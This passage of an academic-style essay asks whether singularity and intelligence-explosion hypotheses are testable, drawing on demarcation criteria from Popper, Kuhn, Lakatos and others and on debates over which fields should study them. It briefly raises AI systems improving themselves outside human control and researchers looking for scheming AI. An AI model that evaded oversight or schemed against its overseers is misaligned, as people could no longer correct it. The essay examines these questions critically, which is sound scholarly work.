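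Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, draws more specific parallels. In both traditions, history leads up to a moment that ends illness, ageing and death. Both also describe signs that the moment is near. The Book of Revelation lists sacrifices and destructions that precede the last battle, and Kurzweil lists technical milestones that precede 2045. Kurzweil also fills the role of prophet. Krüger describes *Transcendent Man*, a 2009 documentary about him, as a modern saint's legend in which celebrities praise him and nobody examines his ideas in depth.

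The parallel with Christianity is imperfect. Christian salvation depends on God's judgement of how a person has lived, whereas the singularity is supposed to make immortality available to everyone alive. Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, but Vinge and Kurzweil hold that people cannot foresee what lies beyond the singularity. Singularity writers also disagree about religion. Tipler identifies the final state of the universe with God, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an atheist who wrote a set of "Singularitarian Principles" around 2000, insisted on a sharp separation from religion.

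Some of the resemblance to religion has secular sources. Krüger traces the idea of a law of progress to Enlightenment writers such as the Marquis de Condorcet, and notes that the historian Edward Gibbon already thought human progress began very slowly and then gathered speed. He also connects the singularity with the American myth of the frontier, a boundary that pioneers have to cross from the known world into the wilderness. People who grew up with these ideas might find the singularity appealing without any religious longings.

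### Why resemblance to a religion does not make a claim untestable

Even if belief in the singularity resembles a religion, it does not follow that singularity hypotheses are untestable, because some religious claims can be tested. The Millerites, a Christian movement in the United States, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and their prediction failed when the day passed without his return.

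The inference also fails for scientific claims that resemble religious doctrine. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a very dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists were uncomfortable with how closely his theory resembled Genesis. Astronomers tested it anyway, and in the 1960s they found the faint background radiation that such a beginning should have left behind. Conversely, a claim can be untestable even if it has no prophet and promises no salvation. For example, no observation could count against the claim that there is another universe which can never affect this one.

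A critic who wants to show that a singularity hypothesis is untestable has to examine its wording and ask what observation would refute it, which is the question behind Karl Popper's criterion for science. Krüger does not attempt this in general, and says that his article is not a scientific evaluation of the singularity. He does observe that Kurzweil's criteria for recognising a singularity are vague. This is a valid objection to Kurzweil's version, and it does not depend on Kurzweil's references to God.

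The comparison with religion is still useful as a warning about how believers may treat a failed prediction. After the disappointment of 1844, some Millerites made their claim untestable by deciding that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven. Believers in a singularity could do the same by announcing in 2045 that it had already happened unnoticed. Krüger finds that Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky grew more cautious with age, while Kurzweil did not. Proponents can guard against such reinterpretation by writing down beforehand what would count as failure, as the 2013 volume's editors asked.

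### Nordmann's "if and then"

People can misuse even a testable hypothesis before anyone has tested it. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) observes that ethicists often begin a sentence with a possible technology and end it with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the possibility is treated as a fact, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present". Nordmann, a philosopher of science, was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement and did not name the singularity, but his objection applies to it too.

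Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. It is legitimate to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the next step, which he calls "foreshortening the conditional", anyone who doubts that research can achieve immortality within a relevant period becomes an accomplice to murder, however remote the prospect. This turns a disputed forecast into a moral duty to support the research.

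Claims about an intelligence explosion can also shift from a conditional to a prediction without any new evidence. It is reasonable to say, "If machines learn to design better machines, people may lose control of them, so it is worth asking how to keep control." The claim is foreshortened when the "if" is dropped, as in "An intelligence explosion is coming, so whoever questions this research is gambling with human survival."

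Nordmann argues that discussing singularity forecasts rewards credulity, because a forecast gains authority merely from being discussed. He cites a newspaper article that called memory implants anything but far-fetched because other forecasters had predicted more extreme things. He says such discussion also wastes ethical concern, which he regards as scarce, on remote possibilities when existing technologies need attention. He also scorns graphs that stretch Moore's law into a law of all technology, and says they have no standing among academic historians of technology.

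One answer to Nordmann's objection is that an unlikely event can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. A homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. Chalmers's argument from the stakes has this form, and it keeps the "if" explicit. It avoids the objection if someone has a defensible estimate of the probability, but otherwise it rests entirely on the size of the imagined disaster.

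Michelfelder (2011) offers a different defence in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, drawing on the history of environmental ethics. She argues that speculation about computing can reveal neglected values, suggest new ways of framing an issue, and prompt questions that nobody would otherwise ask. These are good reasons to imagine possible futures, but they do not justify treating one of those futures as a fact, so Michelfelder and Nordmann can both be right.

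Nordmann also gives an example of a conditional that people handle properly: if global warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within decades. People respond by asking whether the warming will continue and whether they can do anything to stop it, and both questions direct their attention to present conditions. Researchers can now study an intelligence explosion in the same way, because AI laboratories report measured effects of AI on their own research. They can ask whether this existing trend will continue and whether anyone can alter it. But anyone who concludes from a measured speed-up that an explosion is certain is still foreshortening the conditional.

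### Grba's criticisms and the present evidence

Some critics still treat singularity claims as faith, even now that capable AI exists. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) describes the singularity as a fusion of religion and enthusiasm for technology. He also reports that some scholars call the study of existential risk pseudoscientific because it relies on events that nobody can predict. Existential risk is a neighbouring field that covers risks from many causes, so this criticism applies to singularity hypotheses only to the extent that they also rely on such events.

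Grba's own central objection is that intelligence has no precise and comprehensive definition, so nobody can reliably say what level a machine has reached. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's forecast of a billionfold gain in intelligence, but a much weaker one to a hypothesis about the pace of research. A laboratory can record how long a task takes with and without AI assistance, and doing so doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

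Grba also argues that a singularity would be a unique event, so forecasters have no precedents against which to calibrate their predictions. But a unique event can have parts that repeat. Engineers had tested the rockets and docking manoeuvres many times before the first Moon landing. An intelligence explosion would consist of successive generations of machines, and researchers can compare each generation with the one before. They cannot learn from these comparisons whether the pattern will hold for machines far more capable than any they have observed, so part of Grba's objection remains.

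Grba borrows a test for speculative stories from another critic. He says that in many such stories, "magic" can replace "superintelligence" or "singularity" with nothing lost. For example, changing "Superintelligence will abolish death" to "magic will abolish death" does not change what a reader should expect to observe. Some claims pass the test, though they may still be wrong. "Before 2045 an AI system will design a more capable successor without human help" becomes nonsense if "magic" replaces "an AI system", because the original describes a machine, a task and a deadline.

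Better measurements do not make the promise of personal immortality more credible, because however fast AI makes research, the results will not show whether an upload of Anna would be Anna. Proudfoot's objection is therefore as strong as it was in 2013. The part of the fideism argument that relied on machines being incompetent has lost most of its force.

Much of the rest of Grba's paper is about money and influence. He notes that the funder Open Philanthropy gave about $413 million in grants for research on AI risks between 2012 and 2024, and he argues that talk of distant dangers helps large AI companies win favourable rules. Such motives cannot make a hypothesis false or untestable, but they give outsiders a reason to want independent checks. That reason is stronger now than when the evidence consisted of philosophers' arguments, because some of the new measurements come from companies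 that sell the systems they measure.

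## The case for leaving the questions to established fields

Scholars who would leave the subject to established fields argue that independent checks do not require a new discipline if people who already have the right training can carry them out. In their view, a singularity hypothesis combines several claims, and economists, computer scientists and philosophers can each test the ones within their own field. A professor of singularity studies would have to learn all these fields and would probably be less skilled in each than a specialist.

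### Dividing up one claim

Many people who work on AI now believe, roughly, that automating AI research will bring superintelligence within a few years. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides their view into three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams points out that each prediction combines a direction with a speed. Someone can therefore expect AI to take over AI research and still reject the timeline of a few years.

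The claim could be divided among the fields like this:

| Part of the claim | Field | What its researchers would study | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | Machine learning | How much of a project AI systems finish without help, from choosing the question to checking the result | AI systems complete set tasks, but people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers |
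| Automation speeds up progress | Economics | Returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research effort buys | Each improvement takes so much more work than the last that progress slows down |
| Faster progress leads to superintelligence | Philosophy and machine learning | Which abilities "superintelligence" covers, and whether systems are gaining them | AI improves at tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, but hardly at all elsewhere |
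| It takes only a few years | Economics and engineering | How long people need to build chips and power stations and to run experiments | A step that nobody can skip takes decades |

The claim does not mention danger. AI safety researchers would ask whether people could still control the resulting systems.

Even the first row of the table involves several steps. In September 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan commented on a chart in which Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, graded how far AI had automated its work. Some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan answered that delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process. An automated process doesn't guarantee faster progress either, let alone recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build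 better AI systems that in turn build better ones. His evidence came from software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. Researchers can test each of these steps without a theory of the singularity.

### How the word "singularity" receded

According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It was the best-known research group with "singularity" in its name, but it dropped the word in January 2013 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A few months later, the Springer volume's reviewers were discussing a new discipline.

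MIRI (2013) gave a commercial reason for dropping "Singularity" from its name, although the change looks like an attempt to avoid a disreputable word. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two agreed that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion between the brands. Scientific respectability may still have affected the choice of the new name. In MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), the executive director reported market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation with too narrow a name. MIRI also said that its new website reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* was glad of the change because "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

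The philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014) because he thought people used it in too many different senses and it had picked up utopian, almost millenarian overtones. He preferred more precise terms, such as "intelligence explosion". His book was a bestseller and probably did more than MIRI's new name to change how researchers talked.

The term "singularity" is now used mainly in popular writing. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, still put "a singularity story" in the headline of the newsletter *Import AI 458*. But people who argue about the same prospect now tend to call it recursive self-improvement. In autumn 2026, Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and Patel (2026) defended the expectation of superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. The economics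 writer Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubted that discussions of AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion.

These writers argued in newsletters and on a podcast, so Chalmers's 2010 complaint that most of the discussion took place outside universities still applies to a good part of it. That counts against the view that the established fields have taken over. The new vocabulary does make it easier for them to do so, because it replaces "the singularity", which no one is trained to study, with more specific questions. A machine-learning researcher can find out, for example, whether an AI system has helped to build a better successor.

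### The economics of transformative AI

Economists have gone furthest in adopting part of the subject, under the name "transformative AI", which usually means AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges". Some are familiar economic questions, such as how AI will affect growth, innovation and the distribution of income. The others concern who makes decisions, rivalry between countries, how information spreads, how dangerous the technology is, whether people's lives improve and how society gets through the transition. Several of these overlap with the fifteen questions that Eden and colleagues put to their contributors, but economists have mostly left out questions of definition, such as when a machine's intelligence equals a person's.

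The same three economists organised a two-day workshop at Stanford in September 2025. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported it, according to *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025) from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists. The papers became *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a University of Chicago Press book edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). Its subjects range from faster scientific discovery and lost jobs to possible existential risks. Discussants comment on the papers, much as critics replied to the essays in the Springer volume. The three also helped to edit a collection of 21 essays on the same theme (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Korinek directs an Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, according to an author's note from the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

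A specialty can grow this way inside an existing discipline. The economists have a research agenda, meetings and a book, but they did not need a new degree, because they already know how to estimate productivity or model growth, and some have tested growth data for signs of a singularity. However, few people lead the effort. The same three names appear on the agenda, the workshop and both collections, so the specialty will look more secure once other economists organise some of the work.

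### How AI safety researchers certify knowledge

AI safety is a less settled field to leave the question of danger to, because its members still disagree about what the field is. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the obvious definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The paper argues that this definition conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk about their work.

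Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asked how this field formed and what holds it together. They published in *First Monday*, a journal about the internet and society, and treated AI safety researchers as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Their method was to analyse four kinds of activity:

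- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- safety research
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues found that several overlapping groups had merged into one community. Some members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Others came from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, or from the study of existential risk. Recruitment and research reinforce each other there. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. By then the community has shaped the student's choice of problem, career and reading. Its members also work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas spread well beyond the forums.

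According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study's main criticism is that the community relies heavily on personal trust and reputation, and risks becoming a monoculture in which everyone shares the same assumptions. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed added that researchers funded by the tobacco industry have to declare that funding, whereas Ahmed and some colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

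Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how certification works in practice. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the technical discussion takes place, a researcher must win "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Researchers avoid the usual journals and conferences because they are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Transformer also cites a warning that researchers looking for scheming AI could repeat a mistake from the 1970s, when people who hoped that apes could learn language read too much into the apes' behaviour.

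Frazier (2024) takes a contrary view in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. He finds members in many countries and professions and concludes that nobody can easily dismiss the community as insular. But the criticism is about who checks the work, and a varied membership doesn't guarantee independent checking, since a lawyer in Tokyo and a programmer in London can read the same forum and trust the same twenty people.

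Ahmed and colleagues, who criticize a close-knit community, are open to a similar criticism because their own study went through a close-knit review process. The editors of the special issue in which it appeared told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. This does not make the findings wrong.

The practical danger is that only people who already expect an intelligence explosion will review estimates of its risk. Founding singularity studies would not solve this, since the new discipline would probably recruit from the same community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a more direct remedy, a code requiring researchers to share their materials and document how they verified their results, so that outsiders could challenge the results.

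### Hosts and donors

Researchers outside the traditional departments also depend on whoever houses and pays them. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became the most prominent university centre for studying superintelligence. By the institute's own account, its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, even though it had attracted large donations.

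MIRI is not part of a university and depends on donors. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, it had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy and less than $1.6 million from two other funders combined. Transformer, which names Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) as its own main funder, reports that the organisation has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, a large part of the field would have to look for other funding.

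Donor funding can also end suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, made large grants to the AI safety community in 2022 and dissolved the same year when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used their grants to take a semester off teaching. Those professors had teaching jobs to return to. An economist or philosopher with a permanent post can lose a grant and keep working on returns to research or the meaning of intelligence, which is a strong practical argument for leaving the questions with established fields. A supporter of singularity studies could answer that the Oxford institute would have been harder to close if it had been a department with its own students.

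### "AI as Normal Technology"

Some critics want to abandon "superintelligence" along with "singularity". The best-known argument for doing so is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can understand and control AI as they have other powerful tools, and should not think of it as a separate species. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

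Their argument has three main steps:

1. "Intelligence" runs together two different things, capability and power, or what a system is able to do and how much influence it has over the world. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them, "slippery concepts" like intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning. A system could outdo everyone at many tasks and still have little power, because people decide what it may touch.
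2. AI changes society when people use it, and use comes late. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.
3. Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

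In a sequel, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm in not replacing it. A more intelligent program would not by itself get the system replaced. They also doubt that anyone would recognise artificial general intelligence even after it was built. If they are right, researchers who organise their work around the arrival of superintelligence could not identify the event they are waiting for.

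Narayanan and Kapoor do offer narrower predictions that could prove false. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Gradual effects are weaker evidence than they seem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that the two move from "the effects arrive gradually" to "this continues the pattern of past technologies", although effects may be gradual only at first. The objection is sound but limited. An intelligence explosion that began slowly would look like a normal technology in its early years, so slow adoption today cannot rule one out.

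Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for their thesis. In the 2025 sequel they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to it and that it would not lead to superintelligence, but they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. Clark, however, reproduces a statement, backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Only measurements can show whether this belief is correct.

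By September 2026 Narayanan was paying the subject more attention. He still expected no sudden break, because he thought people would keep doing the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. But he now argued that a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, could upset the balance of control and was a better target for regulation than superintelligence. In effect, he considered the mechanism Good described in 1965 worth watching but rejected the conclusion Good drew from it.

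### Who tests how the parts interact

A serious weakness of this division of labour is that every specialist could be right about one part while nobody works out what the parts do together. Suppose machine-learning researchers find that each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and economists find that each new generation takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Combining the two figures shows whether progress will accelerate, which neither figure shows alone. In this case, each generation arrives in three-quarters of the time the previous one took. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that 6.75, and even an endless series would fit within four years. If each generation instead takes three times as much research, the intervals grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, and there is no intelligence explosion.

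AI safety researchers could change the answer again. If they persuade companies to spend six months checking each generation before using it to build the next, no interval can be shorter than six months, and an endless series of generations can no longer fit within any fixed period. Research on the dangers of AI therefore affects how fast AI improves, although the two questions belong to different fields.

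Errors can also arise when one field uses another's results. Machine-learning researchers mostly test AI on tasks that somebody can specify, but Narayanan expects the tasks that nobody can specify to hold up progress. If an economist takes a benchmark score of 90 per cent to mean that AI can do 90 per cent of research, the economist will overestimate how much AI speeds up research, even if the score and the economic model are both correct.

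Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to doubt that the parts can be cleanly separated. They describe their own view and its rival as worldviews, each a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and warn that mixing the two may produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. If so, specialists who work separately may each rely on one of these worldviews and disagree about the whole for reasons that their work on the parts doesn't reveal.

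Those who favour established fields can reply that researchers study interactions all the time without founding a discipline. Economists routinely put research costs and productivity into one model, and the calculation above needs nothing more advanced. Physicists, ecologists and economists who study climate change work in their own departments and assess the evidence together through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Similar collaboration has begun on a small scale for AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were drafting a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has automated research leading quickly to superintelligence. They were also helping to look for indicators that might show which of the two views is right, and planned to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system.

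This reply works well against the demand for a new department, but less well against Eden's original worry that no one was responsible for fitting the answers together. A joint statement depends on the goodwill of people who have other work to do. Governments, by contrast, commission the climate panel's assessments and expect new ones every few years. A standing group with a similar duty could meet Eden's objection while its members all kept their posts in economics, computer science or philosophy.

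## Philosophical and sociological criteria for a science and a discipline

Outsiders need some way to judge work on singularity hypotheses, whether it is done by a new department, a standing panel or the established fields. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over the demarcation problem, the question of what separates science from non-science or pseudoscience. They developed their criteria with astrology, psychoanalysis and creationism in mind, so applying them to the singularity takes some interpretation. Sociologists have studied the separate question of how a group of researchers becomes a recognised field, which can happen even if nearly all of the group's claims are wrong.

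### Claims that forbid something

Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced his interest in the problem to Vienna in 1919, where admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler found confirmation of these theories everywhere. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Freud's and Adler's theories could each explain both men's behaviour. Adler's attributed it to feelings of inferiority, which made one man need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that would contradict either theory, and concluded that their endless confirmations meant very little.

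Einstein's theory of gravity made the risky prediction that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place in photographs of an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had found no shift, it would have refuted the theory. Popper derived his criterion of falsifiability from the contrast between theories that could be refuted in this way and theories that could not. In his view, a scientific theory rules out certain events, and the more it rules out, the better it is. A confirmation counts only if people who did not know the theory would have expected something else.

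Some singularity claims rule out as little as Adler's theory did. For example, a popular new chatbot can be cited as evidence that technology is transforming life ever faster, but so can a public revolt against chatbots, on the grounds that people resist change that comes too fast. The claim that a superintelligence will exist some day has a different defect, which is that a single superintelligence would prove it but no number of years without one would refute it. Adding a deadline would make the claim refutable.

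Popper's criterion is harder to apply to forecasts stated as probabilities. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 has ruled out neither outcome, and can attribute a miss to the other 30 per cent. Evidence can count against the forecaster only over many forecasts, by showing that far more or far fewer than seven in ten of the events given a 70 per cent chance happened. Testing such forecasts therefore requires a long public record of them.

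A theory's scientific standing also depends on how its defenders respond when a prediction fails. According to Popper, events refuted some of Marx's predictions about the coming revolution, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. This saved the theory but made it untestable. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030. If it has not arrived by then, a defender could save the forecast in the same way, by counting any program that beats people at some task as superhuman.

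### What a failed prediction teaches

Thomas Kuhn agreed that astrology was not a science but thought Popper had given the wrong reason. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), he pointed out that many astrological predictions had plainly failed and that astrologers admitted it. They blamed inaccurate planetary tables and clients who didn't know exactly when they were born. Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in these explanations, since doctors and weather forecasters offer similar ones.

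Kuhn thought astrologers lacked puzzles. A puzzle is a problem that practitioners expect to solve with their shared theory and rules, so that failure reflects on the person rather than the theory. An astronomer who mispredicted a planet's position could re-examine old observations, make new ones or adjust the geometry of the model. An astrologer whose forecast failed could not learn how to improve the next one, because the failure had too many possible causes, most of them beyond anyone's knowledge or control. Kuhn concluded that astrology could not have become a science even if the stars had controlled human destiny.

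This criterion is a problem for anyone who predicts the singularity as a single event with a single date. If the date passes without a singularity, chips may have improved too slowly, investors may have lost interest, or intelligence may be harder to build than the forecaster thought. The forecaster can't tell which from the failed prediction alone, and can do little more than pick a new date.

Researchers have more to investigate when a model has separate parts. Suppose a model predicts that AI assistance will cut the time needed to develop the next system from 12 months to 6, but the work takes 10. Researchers can check whether the AI did less of the work than the model assumed, whether finished work waited for human approval, or whether experiments took as long as before. Each possibility is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, and solving it changes the next prediction.

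Kuhn also thought that a field becomes a science when its members stop debating fundamentals and start solving puzzles. Singularity studies had not reached that point in 2013, when Wood complained of too much dissent over fundamentals. But debate can also stop because nobody left in the field doubts the fundamentals, as in the monoculture that critics fear in AI safety. A science differs from such a monoculture in that its members can recognise a failed solution. Kuhn held that practitioners who share puzzles must also share criteria for when one has been solved, and repeated failures by the best people can eventually overturn the theory.

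### Progress over decades

Scientists rarely abandon a theory because one prediction fails, so the philosopher Imre Lakatos judged long series of theories, which he called research programmes. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) divided a programme into a "hard core" of basic claims and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that researchers may change to save the core. Newton's core was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

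A programme is progressive if it predicts novel facts, ones that nobody had thought of or that rival programmes had denied. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict, decades ahead, when a comet would return, and it came back after his death. A programme degenerates when its members only patch it to fit facts already known. Lakatos put Marxism in this class. Its adherents had expected the first socialist revolution to break out in the most industrial countries, and they explained after the event why it had broken out in backward Russia.

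The hard core of the intelligence-explosion programme is Good's argument, and its protective belt contains assumptions about dates, hardware and methods. Researchers who once expected to copy the brain and now expect to train language models have changed the belt. This is legitimate, but it earns them no credit because they were responding to events. They would earn credit if they predicted that AI assistance would shorten the time between generations of systems and it then did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to hold progress back, so the two programmes lead to conflicting predictions about something observable.

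Lakatos's criterion sets no deadline for a research programme to show progress, which is a weakness because a believer can always ask for another ten years. Lakatos wanted critics to treat "budding programmes" leniently because they may need decades, and he thought it honest to stay with a degenerating programme as long as its record remained public. Good published his argument in 1965, so it has already had decades. For most of that time there was little to observe because no machine could do any AI research, but that excuse no longer holds.

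Respected fields have the same problem. *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (Bárdos and Tuboly, 2025) discusses the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's complaint that experimental confirmation has been rare in fundamental physics, especially string theory, for about thirty years. String theorists have still kept their university posts.

The philosopher Paul Thagard took account of how a theory's supporters behave. In a 1978 paper on astrology, he called a theory pseudoscientific if it meets two conditions. First, it has made less progress than its alternatives over a long period and still faces many unsolved problems. Second, its community hardly tries to solve them, shows no concern for comparing the theory with its rivals, and picks its evidence selectively. According to a McGill University article on astrology, neither an unscientific origin nor the lack of a known mechanism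 makes a theory pseudoscientific. Continental drift, for example, was real before anyone could explain it. The same article describes a test in which astrologers averaged one correct match each. Their federation then announced that astrology "may not always give quantifiable results but it works nonetheless".

Under Thagard's criterion, two groups can hold the same singularity hypothesis and receive different verdicts. The contributors to the Springer volume let known critics reply in print, and the *AI 2027* team has worked with Narayanan and Kapoor on indicators that might distinguish the two sides' views. Neither group meets the second condition, so neither is pseudoscientific, even if its theory has stopped progressing. A writer who collects only the forecasts that came true and never mentions a rival explanation comes close to meeting that condition. The criterion's verdict can also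 change over time, which suits a subject whose evidence has changed so much since 2013.

Thagard later added that pseudoscience tends to reason from resemblance. Astrologers linked Mars to blood and war because the planet looks red. Singularity writers risk the same error when they use the black hole as a metaphor, because the metaphor is not evidence about whether people can foresee life after superintelligence.

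### Whether there is a line at all

By the 1980s some philosophers had tired of looking for a criterion that separates science from non-science. Laudan (1983) argued in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* that no criterion from Aristotle onwards had worked and that none was likely to, because the activities people call scientific have too little in common. He objected that Popper's criterion is far too permissive, because flat-earthers and astrologers qualify as scientists as long as they can name some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds.

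In 1981 a judge in Arkansas considered a state law that required schools to give creation science equal time with evolution. Drawing on testimony from the philosopher Michael Ruse, he found that creation science was not science, partly because nobody could falsify it. Laudan did not want creationism in schools either, but he thought the judge's reasoning was wrong. Creationists make testable claims, for example about the age of the Earth, and those claims are false. Laudan thought philosophers should drop the word "pseudoscience" and ask whether the evidence supports each claim.

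Many philosophers came to share his doubts about a universal criterion. Bárdos and Tuboly cite a survey of 176 members of the American association for the philosophy of science, 89 per cent of whom thought there was none. But they also report the philosopher Kirsten Walsh's answer to Laudan's complaint. She finds three demands in Popper: a theory must make predictions that could prove false, its supporters must be willing to test them and give up the theory if they fail, and people should prefer theories that have survived such tests. Laudan's flat-earthers usually fail to meet the second demand, though they meet the first.

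His advice is still useful for singularity studies because it shifts attention from the subject's name to its separate claims. Asking whether the singularity is scientific lumps Moravec's idea of resurrecting the dead together with an estimate of how much AI speeds up programming. Even if that estimate is poor, a better one can replace it.

Other philosophers kept the distinction and gave up the sharp line. Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, a chapter of a 2013 volume, treats science as a family-resemblance concept. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who noticed that games share no single feature. Most have a winner, but solitaire need not have an opponent, and people still know a game when they see one. Pigliucci places fields on a chart with two scales, one for empirical support and one for theoretical understanding:

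- Particle physics scores high on both.
- Economics and psychology have plenty of evidence but incomplete theories.
- String theory has sophisticated mathematics and no new evidence.
- Astrology scores very low on both.

He classes the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) as a proto- or quasi-science because it has found nothing so far and its theory has hardly advanced since the 1960s.

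The intelligence explosion hypothesis probably belongs near SETI on the chart. Its theory consists mainly of a few growth models, and nobody has observed such an explosion. It is more likely than SETI to move up, because new AI systems appear every few months and researchers can measure them, while a SETI researcher may wait a lifetime for a signal. The promise of immortality through uploading sits lower, because nobody has emulated a human brain and the promise relies on a theory of identity that leads to the contradiction Proudfoot found.

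Pigliucci admits that scales of this kind would need numbers, and that people would dispute those numbers. Longer lists of criteria have the same problem. The philosopher Mario Bunge named ten components of a scientific field, including a trained community, an up-to-date formal background and a growing fund of well-confirmed knowledge. He called a field that roughly has all ten a protoscience, and one that is also getting closer to having them fully an emerging science. Bárdos and Tuboly calculate that if any seven of the ten were enough, a field could qualify in 176 different ways. Both geology and physics could then qualify, but nobody has shown why the threshold should be seven.

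Sven Ove Hansson returned to defining pseudoscience, but he applied his definition to statements rather than whole fields. He counts a statement as pseudoscientific if it deals with a subject that science covers, is so unreliable that it cannot be trusted at all, and belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge available. A paper that models an intelligence explosion and lists reasons to doubt its conclusions can be badly wrong without being pseudoscientific, because it makes no such claim to reliability. A brochure that sold uploading as established science would meet the third condition, and little reliable evidence supports its promise of survival.

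More recently, *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience* (Hansson, 2025) proposed that philosophers should define pseudoscience and leave specialists in each science to diagnose particular cases. This supports the view that economists should judge claims about growth and computer scientists should judge claims about software. The proposal works less well for claims that depend on how growth and software interact, because it is not obvious who the specialist would be.

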